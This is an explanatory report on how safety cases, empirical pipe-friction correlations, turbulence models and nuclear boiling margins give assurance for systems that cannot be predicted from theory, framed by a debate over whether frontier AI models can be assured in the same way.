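# How engineers and drug regulators assure systems they cannot predict from theory, and what this shows for AI

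## What has to be predictable before a system can be called safe

Safety assurance means establishing, before a product goes into general use, that it is unlikely to do serious harm, and showing this to someone who can refuse to approve it. Aircraft makers do this for aviation authorities, reactor operators for nuclear regulators, and drug companies for medicines agencies. In each case, the regulator has to decide before most of the evidence is available. An airliner's test programme involves a handful of aircraft over a few years, and the fleet then flies for decades and encounters weather and mistakes that no test crew faced. Every approval therefore depends on a prediction, and somebody has to explain the basis for it.

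Many industries set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread partly because of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly asked companies to follow design rules, and critics objected that a company could do so without ever examining the safety of the whole plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, which defines "safe enough"; an argument that the system meets it; the evidence for that argument; and a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds.

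Some people fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) compare two arguments whose objective is to rule this out. The stronger argument is that such an explosion needs more fissile material than the designers put in the core. The evidence would be the design documents and the fuel records, and the scope is a reactor of that design loaded with that fuel. In the weaker argument, the core does hold a significant amount of fissile material, but calculations show that a meltdown would be very unlikely to bring it into a critical arrangement. This argument depends on predictions about how a core melts, while the stronger one requires little more than an inventory of the fissile material.

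A safety case needs more than a long list of passed tests. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but that test is one step in a longer argument that the aircraft is safe.

### The claim about missing regularities

Several writers doubt that anyone can build such an argument for a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. These models are trained networks: their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that a training process has adjusted, and no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Put in full, the doubt runs like this:

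1. A conventional safety case rests on predictive models that engineers have checked against measurement.
2. Those models work because physical systems have regularities. Steel of a given grade yields at about the same stress every time.
3. Trained networks have no regularities of comparable quality.
4. So nobody can assure AI in the way that engineers assure bridges and reactors.

A predictive regularity is a stable relation that lets someone infer how a system will behave in conditions not yet observed. Without one, a test result shows only how the system behaved in that test.

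*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) comes closest to defending the whole chain. Worden says engineers always have an input-output theory of what they build, which gives the device's output for any set of inputs. Testing is worthwhile because it raises confidence in the theory, which then covers untested cases. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its safety case doesn't need to cover streets, fields and beaches.

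Worden's counterexample is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, it could fail on the next pair of numbers, because the entries have no known connection to one another. A pocket calculator is different because it follows a procedure that can be described briefly. Someone can use that description to prove that the calculator works for every pair, then check the description with a modest number of tests. Worden groups large neural networks with the lookup table, because the only complete theory of a network would be the list of its weights, and the only way to predict the network's output from that list is to run the network on the same input.

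The example does not establish Worden's view that no future engineer could remove this barrier, because a long list of weights may still have a shorter description. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are looking for shorter descriptions by trying to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, though Buhl and colleagues called the field nascent in 2024.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make a more limited claim, based on long experience with safety-critical software. They write that assurance generally depends on a strong understanding of how an implementation works, and that this understanding is currently hard to get for machine-learned components. Evaluators instead rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods "deliver very low confidence", and that AI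 evaluation methods "lack theories that allow behaviours to be assured with quantifiable confidence".

"Theory" in that sentence means an accepted reason for drawing a useful conclusion from a measurement. Software engineers, for example, may test a program to a standard known as MC/DC, which requires the tests to exercise each condition in the program's decisions separately. If the tests find no errors, a theory of MC/DC testing justifies the conclusion, in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, that the program contains no unreachable code. If a language model refuses ten thousand harmful requests in testing, no equally accepted theory justifies a conclusion about the requests that nobody tried.

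The regularity that Bloomfield and Rushby find lacking in AI need not be physical. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), compares AI with ordinary software, which engineers can assure because they know exactly how it works. Ordinary software is predictable because people wrote its instructions and can read them. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the workings of AI components are unknown, and they propose treating these components as untrusted black boxes surrounded by external checks. They consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy in itself, but they do not conclude that nobody can use one safely.

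A separate difficulty, often confused with this one, is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot list the hazards of its surroundings as an autopilot's designer can. This would be a problem even if everyone understood how the model worked. Experience in aviation suggests that it is a serious one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents in modern aircraft have stemmed from the safety requirements themselves, and none from a failure to verify that the system met them. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had properly addressed the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

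*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap in similar terms but draws milder conclusions. It says that classical safety cases "depend on predictability", meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs and engineers understand the components well. With AI models, developers discover many capabilities only after training, and behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt or with further training. But Lee and colleagues also grant that traditional safety cases already cope with probabilistic risks, human operators and conditions that drift over time. They propose templates for AI safety cases, which suggests they think such cases are feasible.

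The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, wrote in 2024 that safety cases for such models face more uncertainty than those in established industries "due to lack of established theory and practice". It judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Developers held a similar position two years later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as something to build towards and cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the obstacle to matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

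The counter-claim is that the lack of physics-like laws for neural networks does not by itself rule out assurance. Engineers and regulators already certify machines full of turbulence and unstable combustion, and approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. They use measurements to establish some limited regularity, then keep the product within the conditions where it holds. On this view, an engineering model needs only to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase that Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

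### Four things that "predictable" can mean

Both sides of this dispute use the word "predictable", which covers at least four different abilities. A system can have some of them without the others.

**Derivation from mechanism** means working out a system's behaviour from an account of its parts and the laws they obey. For example, a child of 30 kilograms sitting 2 metres from the pivot of a seesaw balances a child of 40 kilograms at 1.5 metres, because 30 × 2 and 40 × 1.5 both equal 60. Nobody has to try it first, and the same rule covers children who have never sat on that seesaw. But the prediction can fail if the account is wrong or incomplete. If the plank is cracked and the calculation leaves out the crack, it won't predict that the plank will break, even though the arithmetic is correct.

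A **forecast of an exact path** is a prediction of where the system will be at each moment. A pool player can forecast a slow shot at a single ball quite well, but no player can predict where all the balls will stop after the opening break, when the white ball hits fifteen others packed together. The collisions follow the same known laws as the slow shot, but tiny errors in the aim grow with each collision until the forecast is worthless. Chaotic systems, such as the weather, generally behave this way.

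**Stable statistics over many cases.** This kind of prediction gives the frequency of an outcome in a large group without identifying which members it will affect. Motor insurers rely on it. If an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 5% chance of making a claim in a year, it should expect 5,000 claims. If the claims are independent of one another, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69, so in roughly nineteen years out of twenty the total will fall between about 4,865 and 5,135. The insurer needs no theory of why any particular driver crashes, but it does need next year's drivers to resemble this year's and the claims to be independent. A hailstorm over a large city breaks the second condition by causing many claims at once, and the total may then fall well outside that range.

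**Stable response within a tested range.** People have learned by trial how the system responds to changes and disturbances, and they rely on it to respond the same way under similar conditions. A baker who has used one oven for years knows that a loaf takes 35 minutes at 200 degrees, that ten degrees more browns the crust slightly faster, and that opening the door for a moment adds about two minutes. The baker may not know how the thermostat works. This knowledge is reliable for the loaves and temperatures already tried, but at 280 degrees the crust may burn before the middle is done, and the baker could not have predicted that from baking at 200.

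Engineers use this last ability even where they also have good physics. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "viability domains", regions of operation within which a system remains safe. Doctors can follow an animal's health through its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Reactor operators can monitor a core through a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of everything inside. A relatively simple protection system can then step in when a reading approaches the edge of the safe region. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also complain that AI lacks theories, say this allows engineers to model safety with limited understanding of the components. Someone still has to establish where the edge lies, and the protection system has to act before the system it protects crosses it.

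An assurance procedure may need only one of these abilities, depending on what it is meant to guarantee. A proof that a calculator multiplies correctly covers every pair of numbers, and only derivation from mechanism can support that. A clinical trial compares how often patients recover in two groups. It doesn't guarantee anything about the next patient, so stable statistics are enough. Even Worden, who insists on a theory of the device, accepts that a self-driving taxi can be safe if nobody can sabotage it and its expected driving safety is better than that of human drivers, which is a statistical comparison. Worden would apply the theory to the controls around the network and leave the network itself unexplained.

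The strength of the safety claim also matters. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative AI safety case in which the developer must show that the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. At that rate, a single system would run for ten million years, on average, before the first such event. Counting past accidents can give a stable rate for frequent ones, such as dented bumpers, but counting alone cannot support a figure this low. The developer would need some further reason to believe it.

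The following sections describe the procedures in the order someone would carry them out. Engineers first fit a formula to measurements and state where it holds, then set a margin between normal operation and failure. They disturb the system on purpose to see whether it recovers, design for the statistics of motions they cannot forecast, and work out how much they can conclude from a run of tests without failure. The later steps come from drug regulators, who decide whether to let people use a product that nobody fully understands and monitor it afterwards. The report then applies the same sequence to a frontier AI model.

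## Fitting a correlation to turbulent flow and stating where it holds

An engineer who has to pump water through a long pipe needs to know how much pressure the flow will lose to friction. In an ordinary pipe at an ordinary speed, the flow is turbulent, and nobody can derive the loss from the laws of motion alone. Engineers instead predict it with an empirical correlation, a formula fitted to measurements rather than derived from theory, and use the result to choose a pump.

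### Why the laws of motion are not enough

A slow or syrupy fluid moves in parallel layers, which engineers call laminar flow. In turbulent flow, the fluid follows irregular paths that cross repeatedly, and eddies continually form and break up. Speed and direction can then differ widely between points that are very close together, as Plus' *Maths in a minute* explains. Doubling the speed doubles the pressure lost to friction in laminar flow and roughly quadruples it in turbulent flow.

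The Reynolds number indicates which kind of flow to expect. It is the fluid's density times its speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's viscosity, and it has no units. Viscosity damps eddies, so a low number goes with smooth, or laminar, flow. According to the Hydraulic Institute, a pump industry body, pipe flow is laminar below about 2,000 and usually turbulent above 4,000. Water moving at 2 metres per second in a pipe 0.1 metres wide has a Reynolds number of about 200,000.

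The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For laminar flow in a round pipe, a student can solve them on paper. A solution for turbulent flow would have to follow every eddy, and the designer wants only the average flow. But averaging the equations creates the closure problem.

Suppose the water at one point moves at 1 metre per second half the time and at 3 metres per second the other half, so its average speed is 2. The equations of fluid flow also contain products of speeds, and the average of 1² and 3² is 5, while the square of the average speed is only 4. The extra 1 comes from the fluctuations and can't be recovered from the average speed. In three dimensions, there are four averaged equations, three for momentum and one for mass. They contain ten unknowns, which are the average pressure, three components of average velocity, and six averages of products of fluctuations.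 Mathematicians can derive further equations for those six averages, but the new equations contain averages of triple products, and the equations for those contain still higher products. Solving the averaged equations therefore requires a relation from outside them, usually from experiment.

Until 2026, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the same equations could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. This settled the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute had posed it. Two months later, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge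 and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that a singularity can form even without an outside force.

Neither proof gives a designer a friction figure. Both concern specially constructed flows, and Freiberger (2026) notes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the practical uses of the equations are unaffected. Even with a proof that smooth solutions always exist, the designer would still need to find the average drag along a particular rusty wall. Florian Schaefer of New York University, quoted by Kovac in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, regards the equations in any case as an approximation with "a certain regime of validity".

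### What physics still contributes

The pipe formula is not a curve drawn through arbitrary data. Consider a straight, level pipe of constant width, running full at a steady rate. Because mass is conserved, the same amount of water passes every cross-section, so the average speed is the same all along the pipe. The water is therefore not speeding up overall, and by conservation of momentum the forces on it must cancel. The extra pressure at the upstream end, acting on the pipe's cross-section, has to equal the drag of the wall:

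pressure loss × πD²/4 = wall drag per unit area × πDL

Here D is the diameter and L the length. This balance holds however complicated the eddies are. Only the wall drag has to come from experiment, and engineers express it through a friction factor, f, in a formula that goes back to Henry Darcy in 1857:

pressure loss = f × (L/D) × (density × speed²/2)

Dimensional analysis then reduces the number of experiments. *AI Buckingham* (2026), which tests software for this kind of analysis, lists five quantities for a rough pipe: density, viscosity, diameter, speed and the height of the wall's roughness. Their units involve only mass, length and time. Since a law of nature cannot depend on whether we measure in metres or feet, the five quantities can affect f only through two unitless numbers, the Reynolds number and the relative roughness (roughness height divided by diameter). Testing every combination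 of ten values of each of the five quantities would take 100,000 experiments, while doing the same for the two unitless numbers would take only 100.

A test in one fluid can therefore also replace a test in another. Air has about fifteen times the kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density) of water, so air at 30 metres per second in the 0.1-metre pipe has the same Reynolds number as water at 2 metres per second, and should have the same friction factor. All this assumes that the list of five is complete.

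### From sand grains to a design chart

In 1933 the German engineer Johann Nikuradse published the experiments that fixed the shape of the relation. *Laws of Flow in Rough Pipes*, the English translation (Nikuradse, 1950), describes how much of the work went into making a wall of known roughness. He sifted building sand to a nearly uniform size and stuck it to the inside of brass pipes with lacquer. In early trials the pressure loss rose within days, because the water was washing the lacquer away and exposing more of each grain. The coating lasted only when he let each of two coats of lacquer dry for three to four weeks.

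Nikuradse then tested six relative roughnesses at Reynolds numbers from 600 to 1,000,000, a far wider span than earlier workers had covered, and found three ranges. At low Reynolds numbers roughness made no difference, because a calm layer of fluid next to the wall was thicker than the grains were tall. At higher ones the layer thinned and grains began to poke through it, shedding eddies that wasted energy. Eventually every grain stood clear of the layer. From there on, f stopped changing with the Reynolds number and depended on relative roughness alone:

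1/√f = 1.74 + 2 log₁₀(pipe radius / grain size)

This gives an f of about 0.060 for the roughest pipe, whose radius was 15 times the grain size, and about 0.020 for the smoothest of the six, whose radius was 507 times the grain size.

Nikuradse claimed these laws for pipes with walls "roughened in the manner here considered". Later engineers would call that an application domain, the range of conditions over which a correlation, test result or approval is meant to hold. Commercial pipes lay partly outside it, because their friction disagreed with the sand-grain curves in the middle range, where roughness is just beginning to matter. Cyril Colebrook and Cedric White traced the disagreement to the mixture of large and small bumps on a real pipe wall. The largest bumps break through the calm layer well before the rest, so the roughness takes effect gradually.

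Their experiment was small. *Advanced iterative procedures for solving the implicit Colebrook equation* (2018) describes a single pipe, 53.5 millimetres wide and 6 metres long, which carried air and had six different inner surfaces made with mixtures of two sizes of sand. The formula that Colebrook published in 1939 joins the smooth-pipe law to the rough-pipe law:

1/√f = −2 log₁₀( relative roughness/3.7 + 2.51/(Re × √f) )

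Re is the Reynolds number. Because f appears on both sides of the equation, the user has to guess a value, calculate a better one and repeat. In 1944 Lewis Moody published a chart that let engineers read f directly instead. He put its accuracy at about 5% for smooth pipes and 10% for rough ones. Cengel and Cimbala's textbook chapter *Flow in pipes* calls an error of 10% or more in such friction factors the "norm" and warns students against treating the results as exact.

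The relative roughness that goes into the formula is partly a fitted number. Bradley and Thompson (1951), in *Friction Factors for Large Conduits Flowing Full*, a manual for the US Bureau of Reclamation, collected flow tests on large pipes from around the world. For each measured loss, they read off the chart the roughness that would account for it, then listed the values beside descriptions such as "light rust". Their published curves are averages, and the original test points fell on both sides of them "with considerable variation". *Two Methods for the Computation of Commercial Pipe Friction Factors* used field data on iron, steel and concrete pipes and found that the best-fitting roughness height depended strongly on the pipe's diameter, so it is not purely a property of the surface.

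Not everyone accepted the underlying law, either. Williamson (1951), in *The laws of flow in rough pipes*, re-examined Nikuradse's data, added experience with large concrete pipes and concluded that engineers should replace the formula with older ones. Decades after Colebrook's paper, Langelandsvik and Kunkel, in *Mean velocity measurements in a commercial steel pipe*, reported what they believed were the first laboratory results for a commercial steel pipe. Its friction lay between the Colebrook curve and the sand-grain curve. By then, engineers had used the Colebrook formula on steel pipes for generations, relying on its record in the field and allowing for its error.

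### Choosing a pump

Take the 0.1-metre pipe again, in new commercial steel with a roughness of 0.045 millimetres, carrying water at 2 metres per second. The relative roughness is 0.045/100, or 0.00045, and the Reynolds number is 200,000. Putting a first guess of 0.02 for f into the right-hand side of Colebrook's formula gives 0.0185. Putting that in gives 0.0186, and further rounds leave it there. Darcy's formula then gives the loss over 100 metres:

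0.0186 × (100/0.1) × (1,000 × 2²/2) ≈ 37,000 pascals, or 37 kPa

If the pipe is 500 metres long and the water has to rise 10 metres, the pump must supply 185 kPa to overcome friction and 98 kPa to lift the water, a total of 283 kPa at a flow of 15.7 litres per second. Only the friction is uncertain. Allowing for a 10% error raises it to about 204 kPa and the total to 302 kPa, so the designer would choose a catalogue pump that delivers the flow at slightly more than that pressure. If the true friction is lower, a valve can restrict the flow. The 10% is a rule of thumb, with no stated probability that the real loss stays within it. Reactor engineers, whose methods come next, need more than a rule of thumb.

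Small errors in the wall roughness have little effect on the result. Doubling the roughness to 0.09 millimetres raises f by only about 11%. But Bradley and Thompson's chart includes steel with lumps of rust 1 to 3 millimetres high. At a roughness of 1 millimetre, f rises to about 0.038 and the loss to 76 kPa per 100 metres, so the pump would need to supply 478 kPa. The rust also narrows the pipe, and for a given flow the loss varies inversely with the fifth power of the diameter. A layer of rust 2 millimetres thick all round would raise the loss by about 23% even if f stayed the same.

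The 10% covers only the formula's error in a pipe whose condition the designer knows, not the effects of neglect. The Hydraulic Institute's standard roughness values are for new, clean pipe, and it warns of "probable variations" even there. Age is a poor guide to condition. Bradley and Thompson found 34-year-old steel pipes with friction comparable to new ones, while a thin film of algae with sand lodged in it cut the capacity of the San Diego Aqueduct by 10% in the summer months. To keep the original calculation valid, the owner has to inspect and clean the pipe.

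### When engineers went outside the measured range

Water also loses pressure when it goes round a bend. Engineers had been estimating this loss in large pipes from laboratory tests, and the best available collection of those tests included no pipe wider than 8 inches. When Bradley and Thompson subtracted the accepted allowance for bends from the measured loss in large pipelines, the friction left over for the straight sections was often lower than that of a perfectly smooth pipe. They concluded that engineers had been overestimating bend losses in large pipes by 50 to 100%, though they wanted more confirmation.

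The likely cause was relative roughness. Bumps of a given height matter less in a wide pipe, so a large rough pipe should lose about as much at a bend as a small smooth one. Engineers had applied the figure from small pipes to large ones without correcting for this. In this case the mistake was safe but cost money, because a designer who overestimates losses buys a bigger pipe than needed.

Other extrapolations underestimate friction. The correlation accounts for the height of the bumps on a wall but not for their shape. Bradley and Thompson give a friction factor of about 0.054 for entirely rough walls, but engineers measured 0.10 in the unlined part of the Apalachia Tunnel, where the bare rock makes the passage widen and narrow repeatedly. A designer who used Bradley and Thompson's figure would have predicted little more than half the actual loss. *Laminar and Turbulent Flow in Wavy Pipes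 under Strong Wall Modulations* (2025) also found friction well above that of classical rough pipes when the walls were strongly wavy.

At high speed, drag also depends on a quantity that the list of five leaves out. *Characterisation of rough-wall drag in compressible turbulent boundary layers* (2026) reports experiments on air flowing over rough walls at up to 2.9 times the speed of sound. Drag depended on the Mach number, the ratio of the flow's speed to that of sound, possibly because the protruding bumps created shock waves. Tests on slow water would not have revealed this dependence, however many engineers ran. Engineers have had a correction for smooth walls since 1971, but the paper reports no known correction for rough ones.

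The choice of formula can also cause trouble, because different curves may fit the same data. Heinrich Blasius's early law for smooth pipes holds up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000, but at 10 million it gives a friction factor about 30% below that of the later smooth-pipe law. *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) proposes new formulas in which the friction factor rises roughly in proportion to relative roughness, where the classical law has a logarithm. The straight line is an adequate substitute over the moderate roughnesses in the data, but engineers cannot tell from those measurements alone which form to trust for a much rougher pipe.

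### Fitted constants in simulations of aircraft

An aircraft has no single friction factor, so designers compute the flow around it on a grid of small cells. Most routine simulations solve the averaged equations, so the closure problem arises in every cell. Designers close the equations with a turbulence model, a set of extra equations with constants fitted to experiments.

The k-epsilon model, a common turbulence model, treats eddies as if they made the fluid more viscous. It sets this added viscosity, divided by density, at 0.09 × k²/ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram and ε is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. The 0.09 comes from simple flows along a wall, where eddies gain energy about as fast as they lose it. Measurements in these flows put the turbulent stress, divided by density, at about 0.3 times k. When energy gain and loss balance, the constant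 must equal the square of this ratio, which is 0.09. Another constant comes from measuring how turbulence decays behind a grid in a wind tunnel.

These values work well in flows similar to those used to fit them. They are much less reliable in separated flow, where the stream leaves the surface and fluid near the wall runs backwards, as happens over a wing close to stalling. Gain and loss of turbulent energy no longer balance there, and the standard k-epsilon model tends to predict separation too late or miss it.

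Engineers look for such errors by simulating a flow that someone has already measured, a process called validation. They first refine the grid until the answer stops changing, so that any remaining disagreement comes from the model rather than the arithmetic. One standard case is flow over a downward step. In experiments the stream typically meets the floor again six or seven step heights downstream, and the standard model commonly puts that point 10 to 25% too close to the step. A good result on the step would not validate the model for a swept wing with its flaps down. The test case has to share the features that matter in the intended use, and deciding which features matter takes physical judgement.

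Simulation has therefore reduced physical testing without replacing it. In September 2026 Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence engineering company, told Kovac that about half the time and cost of developing a new aircraft still goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel work. The figure is an estimate, and Beroz has a commercial interest in better software. Wind-tunnel measurements are also usually made outside the range where they will be applied, because a small model in ordinary air runs at a lower Reynolds number than the full-size aircraft. Engineers correct for the difference and check the result in flight.

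Part 25, the US rules for large airliners, requires the manufacturer to show that performance and handling comply by flying an aircraft of the type or by equally accurate calculations based on test results. It does not prescribe wind-tunnel tests for this purpose. A simulation can extend flight-test evidence to combinations of weight and balance that nobody flew, provided the manufacturer can show that it is accurate enough. For stalling, where the flow separates and the turbulence models are weakest, the rules require test pilots to stall the aircraft in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with power off and with power on.

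## Setting a margin at a stated confidence: boiling limits in nuclear reactors

The pump designer's 10% allowance came with no stated probability that it was large enough. Engineers who design fuel for water-cooled reactors have to state that probability for their margin. They are guarding against a kind of boiling that nobody can fully predict from theory. They compare their formula's predictions with test results, then use the size of the errors to set the limit.

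### How boiling stops cooling the fuel

A fuel rod is a stack of uranium pellets inside a thin metal tube, the cladding. Water flowing past the rod carries away its heat. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, high pressure keeps most of the water liquid, but bubbles can form on the hottest parts of the cladding. This kind of boiling cools the rod very well, because each bubble carries heat away and cooler water takes its place.

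The cooling fails if the rod gives off too much heat per square metre. Bubbles then form so fast that they crowd together and keep liquid away from the metal. Vapour conducts heat poorly, but the pellets keep producing as much heat as before, so the cladding has to become much hotter before the heat can escape. Engineers call this a boiling crisis, or departure from nucleate boiling. It begins at a heat flow per unit area called the critical heat flux. A drop of water on a very hot frying pan likewise floats on its own vapour, and so lasts longer than it would on a cooler pan.

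In laboratory tests, engineers usually recognise the crisis when the temperature jumps by 11 to 28°C in under a second. The same crisis in a reactor could soon weaken or melt the cladding.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed formulas for the critical heat flux since it began work in 1975. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues on its staff set out what they had learned in a technical report, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*. They write that nobody fully understands what causes the boiling crisis, though bubble crowding is the accepted explanation. The formulas have improved greatly since 1970, but they still rest more on experimental data than on first principles, so engineers should not apply them outside the range of the data used to validate them.

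The staff would see no reason to reject even a guessed formula if it matched the validation data, behaved sensibly over its intended range and came with a quantified uncertainty. Joshua Kaizer, the lead author, told a panel of outside experts that these models "live and die by the empirical data", according to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2019).

### Turning scatter into a limit

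ABB Combustion Engineering's *ABB Critical Heat Flux Correlations for PWR Fuel* (1999) shows how a fuel vendor produces such a formula. The tests, at Columbia University, used bundles of electrically heated rods that imitated a 5×5 or 6×6 section of a fuel assembly. In such a test, operators hold pressure, flow and inlet temperature steady and raise the power until a rod's temperature jumps. ABB then fitted a formula with six variables, including pressure, flow and the proportion of steam. It chose the form of the equation purely from observed relationships.

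To apply the formula, engineers calculate the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

A value of 2 means the rod could give off twice as much heat before the predicted crisis, and a value of 1 means the crisis should be starting. If the formula were perfect, any value above 1 would be safe.

To allow for errors in the predictions, engineers divide the measured critical flux in each test by the predicted one. If the ratio is 0.9, the crisis occurred at 90% of the predicted flux. The DNBR at that moment was 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so only a limit above that would have prevented the crisis. In general, a test with a measured-to-predicted ratio of *r* requires a limit above 1/*r*.

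No limit can cover every conceivable ratio. The Commission accepts a 95/95 limit, which engineers set so that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of cases fall on the safe side. If the ratios follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the formula is:

limit = 1 / (mean − *k* × *s*)

The multiplier *k* comes from published statistical tables. If engineers knew the true mean and standard deviation exactly, *k* would be 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. But they have to estimate both from a limited number of tests, and the estimates may be too favourable, so *k* has to be larger. For 200 tests it is 1.837.

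With 200 tests, a mean ratio of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.07, the denominator is 1.00 − 1.837 × 0.07, or 0.871, and the limit is 1/0.871, or about 1.15. The hottest rod may give off at most 87% of the predicted critical flux. With the same scatter but only 20 tests, *k* would be 2.396 and the limit about 1.20. With an unlimited number of tests, the limit would still be 1.13, because more testing improves the estimate of the scatter but doesn't reduce the scatter itself.

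ABB calculated a limit of 1.13 for both its new formulas, which the Commission later approved. With 200 tests and a mean of 1.00, that limit would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.063. For ABB's older formula, the Commission had approved limits of 1.15 for one fuel design and 1.19 for another. If two formulas predict the same critical flux, lowering the limit from 1.19 to 1.13 lets a rod produce about 5% more heat. A vendor therefore has a commercial reason to develop formulas that fit the data more closely.

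The 95% applies to the hottest rod in the core when that rod is right at the limit. Most rods run cooler, so the figure does not mean that one rod in twenty overheats. The requirement covers normal operation and the faults expected during a plant's life, such as a brief loss of flow. In boiling-water reactors, where the danger is that the thin film of water on a rod dries out, the rule is usually that at least 99.9% of the rods must avoid the crisis. In a core of 50,000 rods, that would allow 50 to reach it.

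### Checking the tests behind the number

The arithmetic takes a minute, but showing that its inputs are trustworthy takes much longer. Kaizer and colleagues turn this work into a generic safety case, a template that a reviewer can apply to any formula for the critical heat flux. The Commission published the template as a draft for comment in March 2019, and its website lists only that draft.

The main claim is that the formula can be trusted for its purpose. It depends on three narrower claims: that the experimental data are appropriate, that the developers produced the formula logically, and that it has been validated enough. Reviewers keep dividing each claim until they reach statements that evidence can support directly, then rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest.

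Kaizer and Reed Anzalone explained the ranking to the advisory committee with the example of a driver about to cross a bridge. For the claim that the bridge can hold the car, assuming that somebody has checked it is weak evidence, and a recent inspection is much stronger. For the claim that no natural disaster will strike, the top level of evidence is confirmation from a time traveller. They included this impossible level to show what certainty would require. A commuter can accept weaker evidence than an army moving a nuclear weapon across the same bridge. Anzalone acknowledged that, because every claim needs its own support, the method makes it hard to count extra caution in one place against a gap in another.

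The claim about data comes first because the 95/95 calculation can't detect an error that all the tests share. Suppose a laboratory overstates every measured critical flux by 20%. The vendor fits the formula to those measurements, so its predictions are also 20% too high. The ratio of measured to predicted flux still averages 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the limit is still 1.15. In a real reactor, the crisis would typically occur at a calculated DNBR of 1.2, while the rod was still within the limit.

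*Comments on NRC ML19073A249 Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (2019), by the specialist Bao-Wen Yang, describes several ways in which a test can mislead. Laboratories usually work out how much heat escapes from the apparatus under steady conditions without boiling, then apply the same correction during boiling. Yang wrote that this might produce a measurement uncertainty of as much as 20 to 30%. Water can also fall back into the top of the test bundle and cool the rods in a way that would not happen in a reactor, which makes the measured flux too high. Too narrow a gap between the rods and the wall of the test section can have the same effect, because it pushes extra coolant towards the hot centre. Yang praised the draft framework overall but complained that it set no detailed requirements for such corrections.

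The template calls for a comparison with results from another credible laboratory, which should expose some of these errors but would miss any common to both laboratories.

Randomising the order of the tests would also help, because a slow drift in an instrument could otherwise look like an effect of pressure or flow. But a test rig is a large metal structure that heats and cools slowly, and rapid changes can make its seals leak. Kaizer told the committee that random ordering is the one thing these experiments lack, and that reviewers have to allow for this elsewhere.

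Validating the formula requires choosing which of its predictions to compare with the measurement. A reactor analysis divides the coolant into small regions, and the formula gives a critical flux for each. In Kaizer and colleagues' example, a bundle of 25 rods has 36 channels, each divided into 48 levels, giving 1,728 predictions. The experiment yields only one measurement, the power at which the crisis began. Reviewers compare it with the prediction for the region with the lowest DNBR, even if the thermocouples detected the crisis elsewhere, because a reactor analyst will not know the true location.

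Yang thought this too lenient. If the power varies strongly along the rod, a correct value at the wrong height can imply a very different safe power. A formula that repeatedly gets the place wrong may also misrepresent the effect of the spacer grids that hold the rods apart. Kaizer and colleagues agree that a correct location is evidence of good physics, but they do not require it. They require validation to measure the error of the whole procedure that the analyst will later use. For pressurized-water reactors, even changing the computer code normally means repeating the comparison, because the code supplies the local flow and steam content. In 2014 the Commission notified the industry that some fuel safety limit calculations had used inputs inconsistent with the limit values it had approved.

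### Where the formula applies

Vendors state the application domain of a critical heat flux formula as a minimum and maximum for each variable. For example, one of ABB's formulas covers pressures from about 120 to 165 atmospheres and heated lengths from 1.2 to 3.8 metres. Software can easily check these limits. The Commission's staff have most often accepted codes that report an error when a calculation goes outside the limits, and some codes stop running.

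The limits on two variables form a rectangle, and the limits on six form its six-dimensional equivalent, most of which may contain no tests. Suppose a laboratory has tested pressures and flows from low to high, but always raised them together. Low pressure and high flow are each within the tested range, so the software would accept the combination without a warning, even though nobody has tested it.

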